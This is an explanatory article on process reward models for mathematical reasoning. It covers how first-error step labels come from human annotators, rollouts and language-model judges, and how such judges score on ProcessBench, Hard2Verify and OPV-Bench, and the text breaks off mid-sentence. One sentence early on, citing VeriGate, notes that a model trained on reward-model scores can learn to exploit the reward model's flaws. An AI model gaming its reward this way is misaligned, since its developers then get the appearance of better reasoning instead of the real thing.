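# Language-model judges as step annotators, and agreement filtering with rollout labels

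## What step-level correctness labels are and where they come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model retrained to grade reasoning. It reads a problem and a worked solution, usually mathematics written by another language model, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the step is correct. A step is one segment of the solution, in practice a paragraph. The simpler alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives the whole solution a single score for whether its final answer is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both and points out that a PRM has to learn from solutions whose individual steps carry correctness labels, which are hard to get.

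Step labels matter because the PRMs trained on them have three main uses: ranking finished solutions, steering a search while the solving model is still writing, and rewarding that model step by step during reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers these uses at length. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the first and third on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Step-by-step reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Using the PRM to pick among many sampled solutions then raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%. However, *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the PRM is itself a flawed learned model, and a model trained directly on its scores can learn to exploit those flaws instead of reasoning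 better.

A concrete case helps. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions, print an attempt by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It begins like this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
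4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The example in *PROCESSBENCH* ends with the answer n = 28, which is wrong because cos 568° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about +0.88. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but step 3 omits the minus sign in the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The right answer is 152, since cos θ = cos(360° − θ) and 360 − 208 = 152.

### Why the final answer is not enough

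Final-answer labels are easy to produce, since a program only has to compare 28 with 152 to mark the solution wrong. But the label covers the whole solution, including its two correct steps, so an ORM trained on such labels has to learn where errors occur without step-level labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes this as a credit-assignment problem. It gets worse on hard questions, where most sampled solutions contain an error and another "wrong" label adds very little information, whereas a step label shows how many steps at the start are correct and where the mistake is.

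The opposite case is worse, because a solution that reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step passes the final-answer check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early DeepMind comparison, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people check the steps of GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer. For the best model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, 12.4% of those solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for their best method with step-level feedback. These numbers are noisy, since the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if two raters must both flag an error and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

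Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step are far more common on harder problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found wrong steps in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions they collected for GSM8K and 18.8% of those for MATH. For two sets of Olympiad-level problems, the figures were 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models from 2024, and the shares for stronger models could well differ.

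It took longer to establish whether step labels also lead to more correct final answers. Uesato and colleagues found little difference on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more labels, and found a clear difference. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, their PRM picked a solution with the right answer from 100 samples 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models had trained on very different data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison that varied only the form of supervision, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier null result to scale, because a few step labels work about as well as a great many answer labels.

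### The first-error label

Nearly all of this work uses first-error labels. A solution's first-error label is the position of its earliest wrong step, or "no error" if there is none. For the cosine solution, the label is step 3. It is 2 in the ProcessBench file because the benchmark counts steps from 0, with −1 for solutions without errors. Besides arithmetic mistakes, the ProcessBench annotation guide lists invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing conditions or justifications as errors.

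Labelling stops at the first error because annotators could reasonably disagree about the steps after it. In step 4, the statement cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true and follows from what comes before it, but it doesn't help solve the problem because the solution has already gone wrong. One annotator could mark it correct and another wrong. Zheng and colleagues make the same point in their ProcessBench paper with a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra afterwards may be valid, but it still uses the wrong value.

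Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for stopping at the first mistake. When a solution has no easily checked final answer, finding its first mistake takes no more work than deciding whether it is correct. Labels past that point would also have given their PRM an even larger information advantage over the ORM, making the comparison between them less clear.

Stopping at the first mistake is a convention, and the earliest work used a different one. The DeepMind annotators also marked the first major mistake, but Uesato and colleagues then counted every later step as incorrect. This is consistent with their definition of the label, which was whether all the steps so far were correct.

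### From label to training loss

A first-error label becomes a sequence of training targets, with a 1 for each step before the first error, a 0 for the first wrong step, and nothing for later steps. A solution with no errors becomes (1, 1, …, 1). The cosine solution becomes (1, 1, 0), so step 4 is not used in training.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, write out the usual loss, binary cross-entropy. If k is the number of labelled steps, y_i the target for step i, and p_i the PRM's probability that step i is correct given the problem and the steps before it, then

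$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Suppose a half-trained PRM gives the three steps scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The first two loss terms are 0.05 and 0.11, the third is −log(1 − 0.70) = 1.20, and the average is 0.45. Nearly all of the loss comes from step 3, where the PRM scored a false identity at 0.70. If further training lowers that score to 0.20 without changing the other two, the loss drops to 0.13.

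Developers take a pretrained language model, replace the output layer that predicts the next word with a small one that gives a probability of correctness, and read that probability at the end of each step. To predict the first error, they find the first step that scores below a threshold, usually 0.5. This rule gives no error for the half-trained PRM above and step 3 for the improved one.

The targets so far are hard labels, a yes or no for each step. Some methods instead produce soft labels, which are fractions between 0 and 1. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train on soft labels with a squared-error loss in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

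A flawed solution contributes exactly one zero, so the position of that zero matters a great deal. If an annotator had put the first error of the cosine solution at step 4, the target would be (1, 1, 1, 0), and training would push the PRM to accept the false identity and reject a true statement. A label that is off by one position is therefore worse than no label for the steps it affects.

### Three sources of labels

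**Human annotators.** The standard human-labelled set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their study. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral, and in the phase that produced about 95% of the labels they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but scored well with their current PRM, because they expected these to be the most useful for training it. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer.

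A **rollout** is a continuation that a model samples from a partial solution through to a final answer. Wang and colleagues used rollouts to label steps without annotators. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and their labels depend on how often rollouts from that step reach it. This is a noisy measure of correctness because a rollout can recover from a mistake. Papers also call this method Monte Carlo (MC) estimation. Math-Shepherd, the name of both the method and its PRM, used eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and covered about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The method requires problems with known answers and a lot of computing. At eight rollouts per step, a six-step solution needs 48 rollouts.

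A judge is a general language model that receives a problem, a solution and an instruction to check the steps. A judge label is the first-error label taken from its verdict. Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge over 860,000 solutions. Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A judge doesn't need a reference answer, and it assesses what a PRM is supposed to learn, which is whether each step is correct. But its labels can only be as good as its mathematics. If it misses the sign error in step 3, the PRM will be trained on the wrong label.

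### Two yardsticks

A more direct way to test a PRM is to have it find the first error in each solution and compare its answers with human labels. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if any. It measures accuracy separately on solutions with and without errors. When there is an error, the model must identify the exact step, so reporting step 4 for the cosine solution counts as a miss. When there is none, the model must report no error. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, unlike the usual classification F1, which combines precision and recall.

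Judges can take the same test. When Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, with a majority vote over eight verdicts, it found the right step in 36.6% of flawed solutions and passed 90.9% of flawless ones. That gives

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 36.6 \times 90.9}{36.6 + 90.9} = 52.2$$

An ordinary average would be about 63.8. The harmonic mean is used because it stays closer to the lower number, and a model that never reports an error gets every flawless solution right without checking anything. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct nearly does this on the same problems. It passed 98.3% of flawless solutions but found the right step in only 0.9% of flawed ones, so its F1 is 1.8. A single ProcessBench score in a paper is normally the plain average of the F1 values on GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

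The older way to evaluate a PRM is best-of-N. A model writes N solutions to each test problem, the PRM picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. The result is the share of problems where the pick was right. Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a PRM scores each step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate probabilities, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. The product slightly penalises long solutions, but the choice seems to matter little. With 1,860 solutions per problem, Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

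A best-of-N score means little without a baseline and a ceiling to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues sample eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. A majority vote among the eight, which uses no PRM, is right 66.2% of the time on average. At least one of the eight is right 74.7% of the time, which is the highest score a PRM could get by choosing among them. A useful PRM has to score within this 8.5-point range, and both ends of the range change when a different model writes the solutions.

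Best-of-N also checks only the final answer. If one of eight attempts at the cosine problem makes two sign errors that cancel and reaches the correct answer, 152, a PRM that picks it gets the same full credit as if it had picked a sound proof.

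## How a language model marks the first wrong step

Researchers used models to label steps before they tried general language models for the job. To compare step labels with answer labels at small scale, Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and had their largest PRM score the steps. They then trained reward models on these scores, using a base model pretrained with about 200 times less compute than the large PRM's. The large PRM also labelled whole solutions, and ORMs trained on those labels beat ORMs trained on a final-answer check, probably because the PRM can catch a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. But this method still depended on human labels, because the large PRM was trained on PRM800K.

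Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, came closer to using a language model as a judge. They prompted GPT-4-turbo, a general model from OpenAI, to go through a solution and explain why each step was right or wrong. On 500 solutions, its verdicts on steps matched existing labels 85.1% of the time for GSM8K and 59.7% for MATH. Some of those labels came from Math-Shepherd's rollouts and may have been wrong, but the team considered the critiques too poor to use. So they put each step's existing label into the prompt and asked GPT-4-turbo only for the explanation. They fine-tuned a reward model on 30,000 of these explanations, then trained it on ordinary yes-or-no labels.

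In that work, the critiques explained existing labels. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order in January 2025 by having the judge write a critique first and a program derive the label from it.

### The prompt

The procedure starts by splitting the solution at its double line breaks, but these don't reliably separate one step from the next. While building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had a break after almost every line, while others packed several deductions into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. Zhang and colleagues used the breaks already in the text for their training data. Each paragraph gets a single label, so a 0 on a paragraph with three deductions gives the PRM no information about which of them is wrong.

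A program then wraps each paragraph in a pair of numbered tags and inserts the problem and the tagged solution into a fixed prompt. The judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, must return one tagged analysis per paragraph, in order, followed by a one-word conclusion, Correct or Incorrect. The prompt has slots only for the problem and the solution, so the judge is not given the right answer.

The judge is given three instructions for its analyses. The first is to verify, recalculate or reflect on each paragraph and write out the checking in detail. A language model does much of its computing by writing, so a judge that had to give its verdict at once would have to rely mostly on how plausible the paragraph looks. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that the best prompted models outperform most PRMs on ProcessBench because they can reason about a step before giving a verdict.

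If the judge finds an error, it must also describe the error's nature and cause and suggest a correction. Zhang and colleagues train the PRM only on the 1s and 0s, not on this text. The requirement is probably meant to reduce false alarms, since a vague suspicion is hard to turn into a specific cause and correction. It also leaves a written reason that a person can check later.

After the first error, the judge must skip the remaining paragraphs and conclude "Incorrect". The reason given in the prompt is that later paragraphs may depend on the error. Stopping also shortens the output and makes it possible to locate the error, since the prompt doesn't require the judge to give the number of the wrong paragraph.

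### From verdict to label

The position follows from where the analyses end. If the solution has n paragraphs and the judge returns k analyses, the format implies this rule:

$$
\text{targets}=\begin{cases}(1,1,\dots,1)\ \text{with } n \text{ entries} & \text{if the verdict is Correct and } k=n\\[2pt](1,\dots,1,0)\ \text{with } k \text{ entries} & \text{if the verdict is Incorrect}\end{cases}
$$

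If the judge analyses the first three of five paragraphs and returns "Incorrect", the first-error label is step 3 and the targets are (1, 1, 0).

The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used to test judges on ProcessBench instead asks the model to give the index of the earliest wrong paragraph as if it were the final answer to a mathematics problem. The benchmark numbers paragraphs from 0, so an index of 2 converts to (1, 1, 0).

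An index is easier to extract and to count in a vote than a position implied by tags, and it stays usable if the model keeps writing after finding the error. The advantage of the tagged format is that it makes the judge write about every paragraph up to the error, and a skipped paragraph shows up as a missing number. Because the two prompts differ, the ProcessBench scores of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are only indirect evidence about the labels it gave to the training solutions. Those scores also come from majority votes, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention voting when they describe their labelling.

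### The cosine solution

Zheng and colleagues include a critique of the cos 568° solution written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. The model accepts step 1 after writing that adding or subtracting 360° doesn't change a cosine, and accepts step 2 after redoing the subtraction, 568 − 360 = 208.

At step 3, the model checks the claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). It first places 208° in the third quadrant, where cosine is negative. This already refutes the step, which sets cos 208° equal to the positive number cos(−28°), but the model doesn't draw that conclusion. It then states that cos(180° + θ) = −cos θ and sets this identity aside as not directly applicable, although θ = 28° would give cos 208° = −cos 28° immediately. It finally refutes the claim by testing θ = 30°, since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2. The model then gives the correct identity, cos(180°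 − θ) = −cos θ, and outputs the index 2.

Counting from 1, that is step 3, which is also the human experts' label. In the tagged format, the critique would have been three analyses and the verdict "Incorrect", which leads to the same targets.

The model found the error by testing one identity, without working out that the answer is 152. Testing the identity is much less work than solving the problem, but the model needed several attempts to find the right test. A judge that writes two sentences per paragraph might have stopped after the first attempt.

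### Outputs that break the procedure

A judge doesn't always follow the format. Gao and colleagues report that their fine-tuned critic sometimes called a step wrong and the overall outcome correct, or the reverse, and that even GPT-4 did this. The other faults in the table below are inferences from the format of the tagged prompt. Each example in the table uses a five-step solution whose first error is in step 3.

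| What the judge returns | Targets under the rule above | Can a program detect the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses 1 to 3, "Incorrect" | (1, 1, 0) | No fault |
| Analyses 1 to 5, "Incorrect", with the error described in analysis 3 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | Not by counting analyses |
| Analyses 1 to 5, "Correct", although analysis 3 describes an error | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Not by counting analyses |
| Analyses 1 to 3, "Correct" | None | Yes, two analyses are missing |
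| Analyses 1 and 2, then the output breaks off | None | Yes, there is no verdict |

The last two faults lose a label or require a second attempt, but are otherwise harmless. The fault in the second row is worse because it looks exactly like a valid report of an error in step 5, so it trains the PRM to accept the false step 3. A simple remedy would be to ask for the index as well as the tagged analyses and reject any output in which the two disagree. This would also catch many of the contradictions in the third row.

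Small errors in the tags can also make parsing fail. Zhang and colleagues print a prompt whose sample answer contains such an error, with the second analysis opening with a tag numbered 2 and closing with a tag numbered 3. If a judge copies this error, a strict parser will fail even if the critique is good. A parser that looks only at the opening tags would avoid the problem.

Indirect evidence suggests that unusable outputs can be very common with weak judges. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed only 20.2% of flawless solutions when Zheng and colleagues took a single output and always chose the most probable next word, but 100% when they took a majority vote over eight sampled outputs. If the model had really marked errors in four out of five flawless solutions, it would be unlikely to pass all of them in a vote. It seems more likely that most of the single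 outputs had no readable index and that the vote ignored such outputs, though this too is an inference.

Discarding unusable outputs may also skew the training data. Long solutions to hard problems need long critiques, which are more likely to be cut off or miscount the steps. If the pipeline drops solutions whose critiques fail, short solutions to easy problems will make up a larger share of the data.

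### Setting up the judge

Zhang's team used a general model as the judge. A few months later, Duan and colleagues followed the same procedure with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They chose it because it outscored every PRM in their ProcessBench comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters, and they regard its score as a practical upper bound for PRMs trained on its labels. A reasoning judge should help most with errors like the one in the cosine solution, where the first checks are inconclusive and the model has to try something else. However, it generates much more text per label, and more of its outputs probably hit a length limit.

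One can also run the judge several times on the same solution and take the most common first-error label. This should remove random slips, such as a miscopied number in one analysis, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as accepting the false identity in step 3. A label on which eight out of eight outputs agree deserves more trust than one with a bare majority.

A small problem with voting on positions is that it can split the votes for an error. Suppose three of eight outputs mark no error, three mark step 3, and two mark step 4. Five of the eight mark an error, yet "no error" ties with step 3 for first place. A pipeline could settle this case in favour of step 3 by voting first on whether there is an error and then on where it is.

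It is harder to decide whether to show the judge the reference answer. In the cosine problem, the reference answer of 152 shows that a solution ending in 28 contains an error, so a judge given that answer should miss fewer errors in solutions like this. But if the judge can't find the real error, it may mark a correct step as wrong. It may also be more likely to pass a flawed solution that ends in 152, because the final answer matches.

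The same choice arose in human labelling. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Zheng and colleagues found that even annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated when unsure of the right approach. This slowed the work and lowered its quality, so the team ended up supplying reference solutions as well as answers.

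A known answer can also be used to check the judge's verdict without being shown to the judge. If the judge finds no error in a solution whose final answer is wrong, the verdict is wrong unless the reference answer or the comparison of answers is faulty. ProcessBench discarded human annotations of this kind, which made up less than 1% of cases. Applying the same test to a judge takes almost no compute. The test can't detect errors that the judge misses in a solution with a correct final answer, or errors that it places at the wrong step.

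### What a judge needs, compared with rollouts

Unlike rollouts, a judge doesn't need a known final answer or sampling from each step. It can therefore label solutions to problems that have no answer a program could check, such as proofs. Lightman and colleagues expect such problems to be the norm in domains more complex than MATH.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that rollout methods usually infer a step's quality from final outcomes. Their labels therefore also depend on the model that writes the continuations. In principle, a judge's verdict doesn't depend on whether any particular model could finish the solution from that step.

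The judge has to be competent at mathematics, and experiments by Gao and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Even with the correct labels in the prompt, explanations written by the small model Mistral-7B lowered their outcome reward model's accuracy in picking among 256 solutions from 86.2% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 35.9% to 34.5% on MATH. Explanations from the much larger Qwen2-72B raised it to 87.5% and 36.8%. A judge has to find the error as well as explain it, so a weak one should do even more harm.

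*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) argues that PRMs and prompted critics are both unavoidably limited by language models' weakness at complex calculation. It proposes instead that a model translate the solution into a formal language for checking. Arithmetic is probably the easier problem to fix, since a judge could in principle hand calculations to a program. Some steps are hard to assess without knowing how the problem should be solved, and on those steps a judge without a reference solution faces the same difficulty as the ProcessBench annotators did.

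## How often language-model judges find the first error

ProcessBench compares a judge's first-error labels with those of human experts, without first training a PRM on them. It is therefore the most direct evidence of how good judge labels are, though its scores depend a lot on which solutions it contains and how its human labels were produced.

### How the benchmark's labels were made

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH and collected solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. They kept 400 solutions for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other sets, chosen so that half the solutions for each set end in the right answer. The experts found an error in 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions and none in the other 1,179.

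Three experts labelled each solution, with the reference solution at hand. If their labels differed, the team added a fourth expert and then, if needed, a fifth, until three labels matched. If no three of the five labels matched, the team dropped the solution. It discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation.

Discarding these solutions probably makes the benchmark easier than real labelling work. Zheng and colleagues concede that the discarded solutions may involve the hardest problems. A judge that labels training data must also label solutions that experts would disagree about, so its accuracy there is likely to be lower than its ProcessBench score.

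The labels that remain are also noisy, and the published agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how noisy. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed 47.8% of the time. Another 25.6% needed a fourth expert, which means that one label in four differed from the final one. The last 26.6% needed a fifth, which means that two in five differed. The average share of expert labels that match the final label is then

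$$0.478 \times 1 + 0.256 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + 0.266 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \approx 0.83$$

For flawless Omni-MATH solutions, the same calculation gives 94%, and the harmonic mean of the two is 88. The means for the other sets are 94 (GSM8K), 92 (MATH) and 90 (OlympiadBench), so a single expert would average roughly 91 on ProcessBench. This overstates an expert's accuracy because each expert's vote helped decide the final label and the most disputed solutions were removed. A judge could in principle score higher by matching the majority more reliably than one expert does. But once scores reach the low nineties, it would be hard to tell a better judge from one that makes the same mistakes as the panel.

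### The scores of 2024

Zheng and colleagues published the first judge scores in December 2024. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge located the first error, and the second is the percentage of flawless solutions that it marked as correct.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 / 96.9 | 43.3 / 94.6 | 31.0 / 94.1 | 28.2 / 90.5 | 58.0 |
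| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 54.4 / 76.6 | 45.8 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.6 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 61.4 / 54.6 | 55.7 / 68.0 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 | 87.9 |

The first two judges are large models that don't reason at length before answering, and both are lenient. They pass more than 90% of flawless solutions on every set, but they locate a much smaller share of the errors in solutions to Olympiad problems than in solutions to grade-school ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues used to label their training data, gave the right label to about 497 of the 1,000 solutions to the difficult Omni-MATH problems, even with a vote over eight outputs.

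GPT-4o has nearly the same average as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but only partly shares its leniency. It located more errors but also reported errors in about 42% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. The two judges would damage a training set in different ways, because missed errors train a PRM to accept false steps and false alarms train it to reject sound ones. Some small models raised far more false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed only 0.8% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, so not all language-model judges are lenient.

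The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini, did better mainly because they found more errors. o1-mini wrongly reported errors in 2% of flawless GSM8K solutions and 8% of flawless Omni-MATH ones, while QwQ-32B-Preview did so in 5% and 32%, respectively. Zheng and colleagues remark that open models had been catching up with proprietary ones at solving problems but still lagged far behind at criticising solutions.

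Each open model's verdict was a vote over eight sampled outputs, while GPT-4o's came from one output, decoded by always taking the most probable next word, and o1-mini's came from one sampled output. When Zheng and colleagues ran the open models the way they ran GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lost less than three points on average, but QwQ-32B-Preview dropped from 71.5 to about 49. Part of that drop may come from the decoding method, which can make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself. Even so, the voted scores are not a reliable guide to how well a judge labels with one verdict per solution.

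### Where judges stood in late 2025

The 2024 scores are still used as baselines. *GPRM* (2026), which introduces a new PRM, lists GPT-4o's 61.9 among its judge scores. Beating that score shows only that a PRM outperforms a 2024 judge. Baselines also differ in how the judge reaches its verdict. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 15 points over a judge, but that judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored by its next-word probabilities, without a written critique.

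*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested several 2025 models in December of that year. Each judge voted over eight outputs and was given no reference answer. The study measured how often a judge identified the exact step of the error, how often it came within one step, and how often it was right about whether the solution contained an error.

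| Judge | Exact step | Within one step | Error or no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 84.7% | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | 84.4% | 89.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek) | 83.2% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (DeepSeek) | 72.1% | 81.0% | 91.5% |

These accuracies aren't comparable with the F1 scores from 2024. Wu and colleagues also report F1, but they compute it from precision and recall on flawless solutions, so gpt-oss-120b's 80.3 isn't comparable with o1-mini's 87.9 either. Weighting the 2024 accuracies by the number of solutions in each set allows a fairer comparison, and gives 59.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 85.2% for o1-mini. By this measure, the best judges of late 2025 had only matched o1-mini, and they needed eight outputs where it had used one. Stronger models have come out since, so today's best judges may do better.

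Wu and colleagues call ProcessBench saturated because most of the long-reasoning models they tested score above 90 on whether an error exists. They attribute this to the benchmark's solutions, which come from models that don't reason at length and make more elementary mistakes. Judges still have a little room to improve at finding the error's exact position. By the agreement estimate above, a single expert's label matches the final one for about 89% of the whole benchmark, and three rather different models scored within two points of each other at around 84%. Some of the remaining gap is real judge error and some is label noise, and an aggregate score can't separate them.

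For training data, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than the total number. gpt-oss-120b misjudged 15.3% of all solutions. It was wrong about whether there was an error in only 3.8% of all solutions. In another 11.5%, it correctly reported an error but put it at the wrong step, about half the time by just one step. A filter that checks only whether the judge and the final answer agree on "right" or "wrong" would keep nearly all of these misplaced labels.

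### Harder benchmarks

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 judges and PRMs on much harder material. The Salesforce team took 80 problems from recent Olympiads, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three frontier models of the time, write the solutions. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading one solution took an average of 90 minutes. Three rounds of review followed. The final dataset has 1,860 labelled steps in 200 solutions.

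One of the benchmark's tasks is the same as ProcessBench's and is scored with the same F1. Reasoning models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The last column of the table below gives the F1 when the judge instead marked every step right or wrong and a program picked out the first step marked wrong.

| Judge | Right step found in flawed solutions | Flawless solutions passed | F1, asked for the position | F1, asked about every step |
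|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 79% | 70 | 76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49% | 79% | 61 | 65 |
| o4-mini | 42% | 93% | 58 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 52% | 52 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 76% | 45 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 81% | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 10% | 43% | 16 | 11 |

The leniency seen in the 2024 judges recurs here, including in reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 here because it passed 98% of flawless solutions and located about 1% of errors. Pandit and colleagues ranked the judges by how well they labelled single steps and found that the weaker ones came close to calling every step correct. Small differences in the table mean little, though. The percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are flawless, so one solution moves the third column by more than two points.

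Part of this leniency may come from the prompts. The annotators had to reject any step with a missing case or an insufficiently supported claim, even if the claim was true. The judges' prompts define a wrong step as one with mathematical errors, logical inconsistencies or a dependence on earlier errors, and don't mention missing justification. Both of the team's worked examples have gaps of this kind. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proves a claim for a single input and then applies it to all inputs. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 splits a proof into cases and leaves one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, judged both steps correct. It might have caught the gaps under instructions as strict as the annotators', but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

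The last two columns can help in choosing between the two prompt formats for labelling. Most strong judges scored higher when asked for a verdict on every step, with Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining ten points. Some weaker judges scored lower, including Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45 to 34. Pandit and colleagues suspect that the format makes a judge examine each step more closely, which helps only if the model is capable enough to benefit. They advise testing both formats on the judge one plans to use.

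Using more compute to label every step helped in one case but not in another. Raising gpt-oss-120b from its low to its high reasoning setting lifted its F1 from 61.5 to 74.6, but a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort outputs from the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely changed the results. Voting had given QwQ-32B-Preview a large gain on ProcessBench. It probably helped less here because a vote removes only random failures, whereas low reasoning effort affects every output.

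Wu and colleagues built a second hard test, OPV-Bench, with 2,200 solutions from strong models. DeepSeek-V3 condensed each long chain of reasoning into a short solution, and experts then marked the first error. Without a reference answer, gpt-oss-120b found the exact label for 57.9% of solutions, DeepSeek-R1-0528 for 56.9% and Qwen3-Max-Preview for 61.0%. The set comes from a pool that the team had filled mostly with cases on which its own verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so judges can be expected to score much lower on it than on ordinary solutions.

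The same study also compares judges with and without the reference answer. On OPV-Bench, seeing the answer raised the score of every general model tested, by about 3 points for gpt-oss-120b and 10 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. On ProcessBench, it lowered the scores of the three strongest judges by about a point each. A plausible explanation is that these judges can already work out most ProcessBench answers, while on harder problems the reference answer gives them new information.

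Two other benchmarks are less informative about judges' labels on mathematics. PRMBench (2025) uses a language model to insert errors into correct solutions, and Pandit and colleagues object that such errors may not resemble those models make when solving problems. LSR-Ben (2026) extends human first-error labels to science and logic. As in ProcessBench, three annotators initially labeled each solution, but about 15% of solutions were discarded, half the ProcessBench rate.

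### Shared blind spots

Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some ability to solve problems before it can find errors in solutions, because their ranking of judges roughly follows how well the models solve very hard problems. Their comparison doesn't control for model size or age. Other evidence suggests that solving ability isn't enough. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, scored 45.5 on ProcessBench, well below the 61.2 of the general model of the same size. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, likewise found that the abilities to answer and to criticise are related but not equivalent.

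Pandit and colleagues also looked at the question problem by problem. They had each of the three frontier models check its own solutions, and found that the share of steps a model judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, the comparison favours that result. If s is the share of correct steps, a the share of those that the judge passes, and b the share of wrong steps that it catches, then the share of steps it judges correctly is

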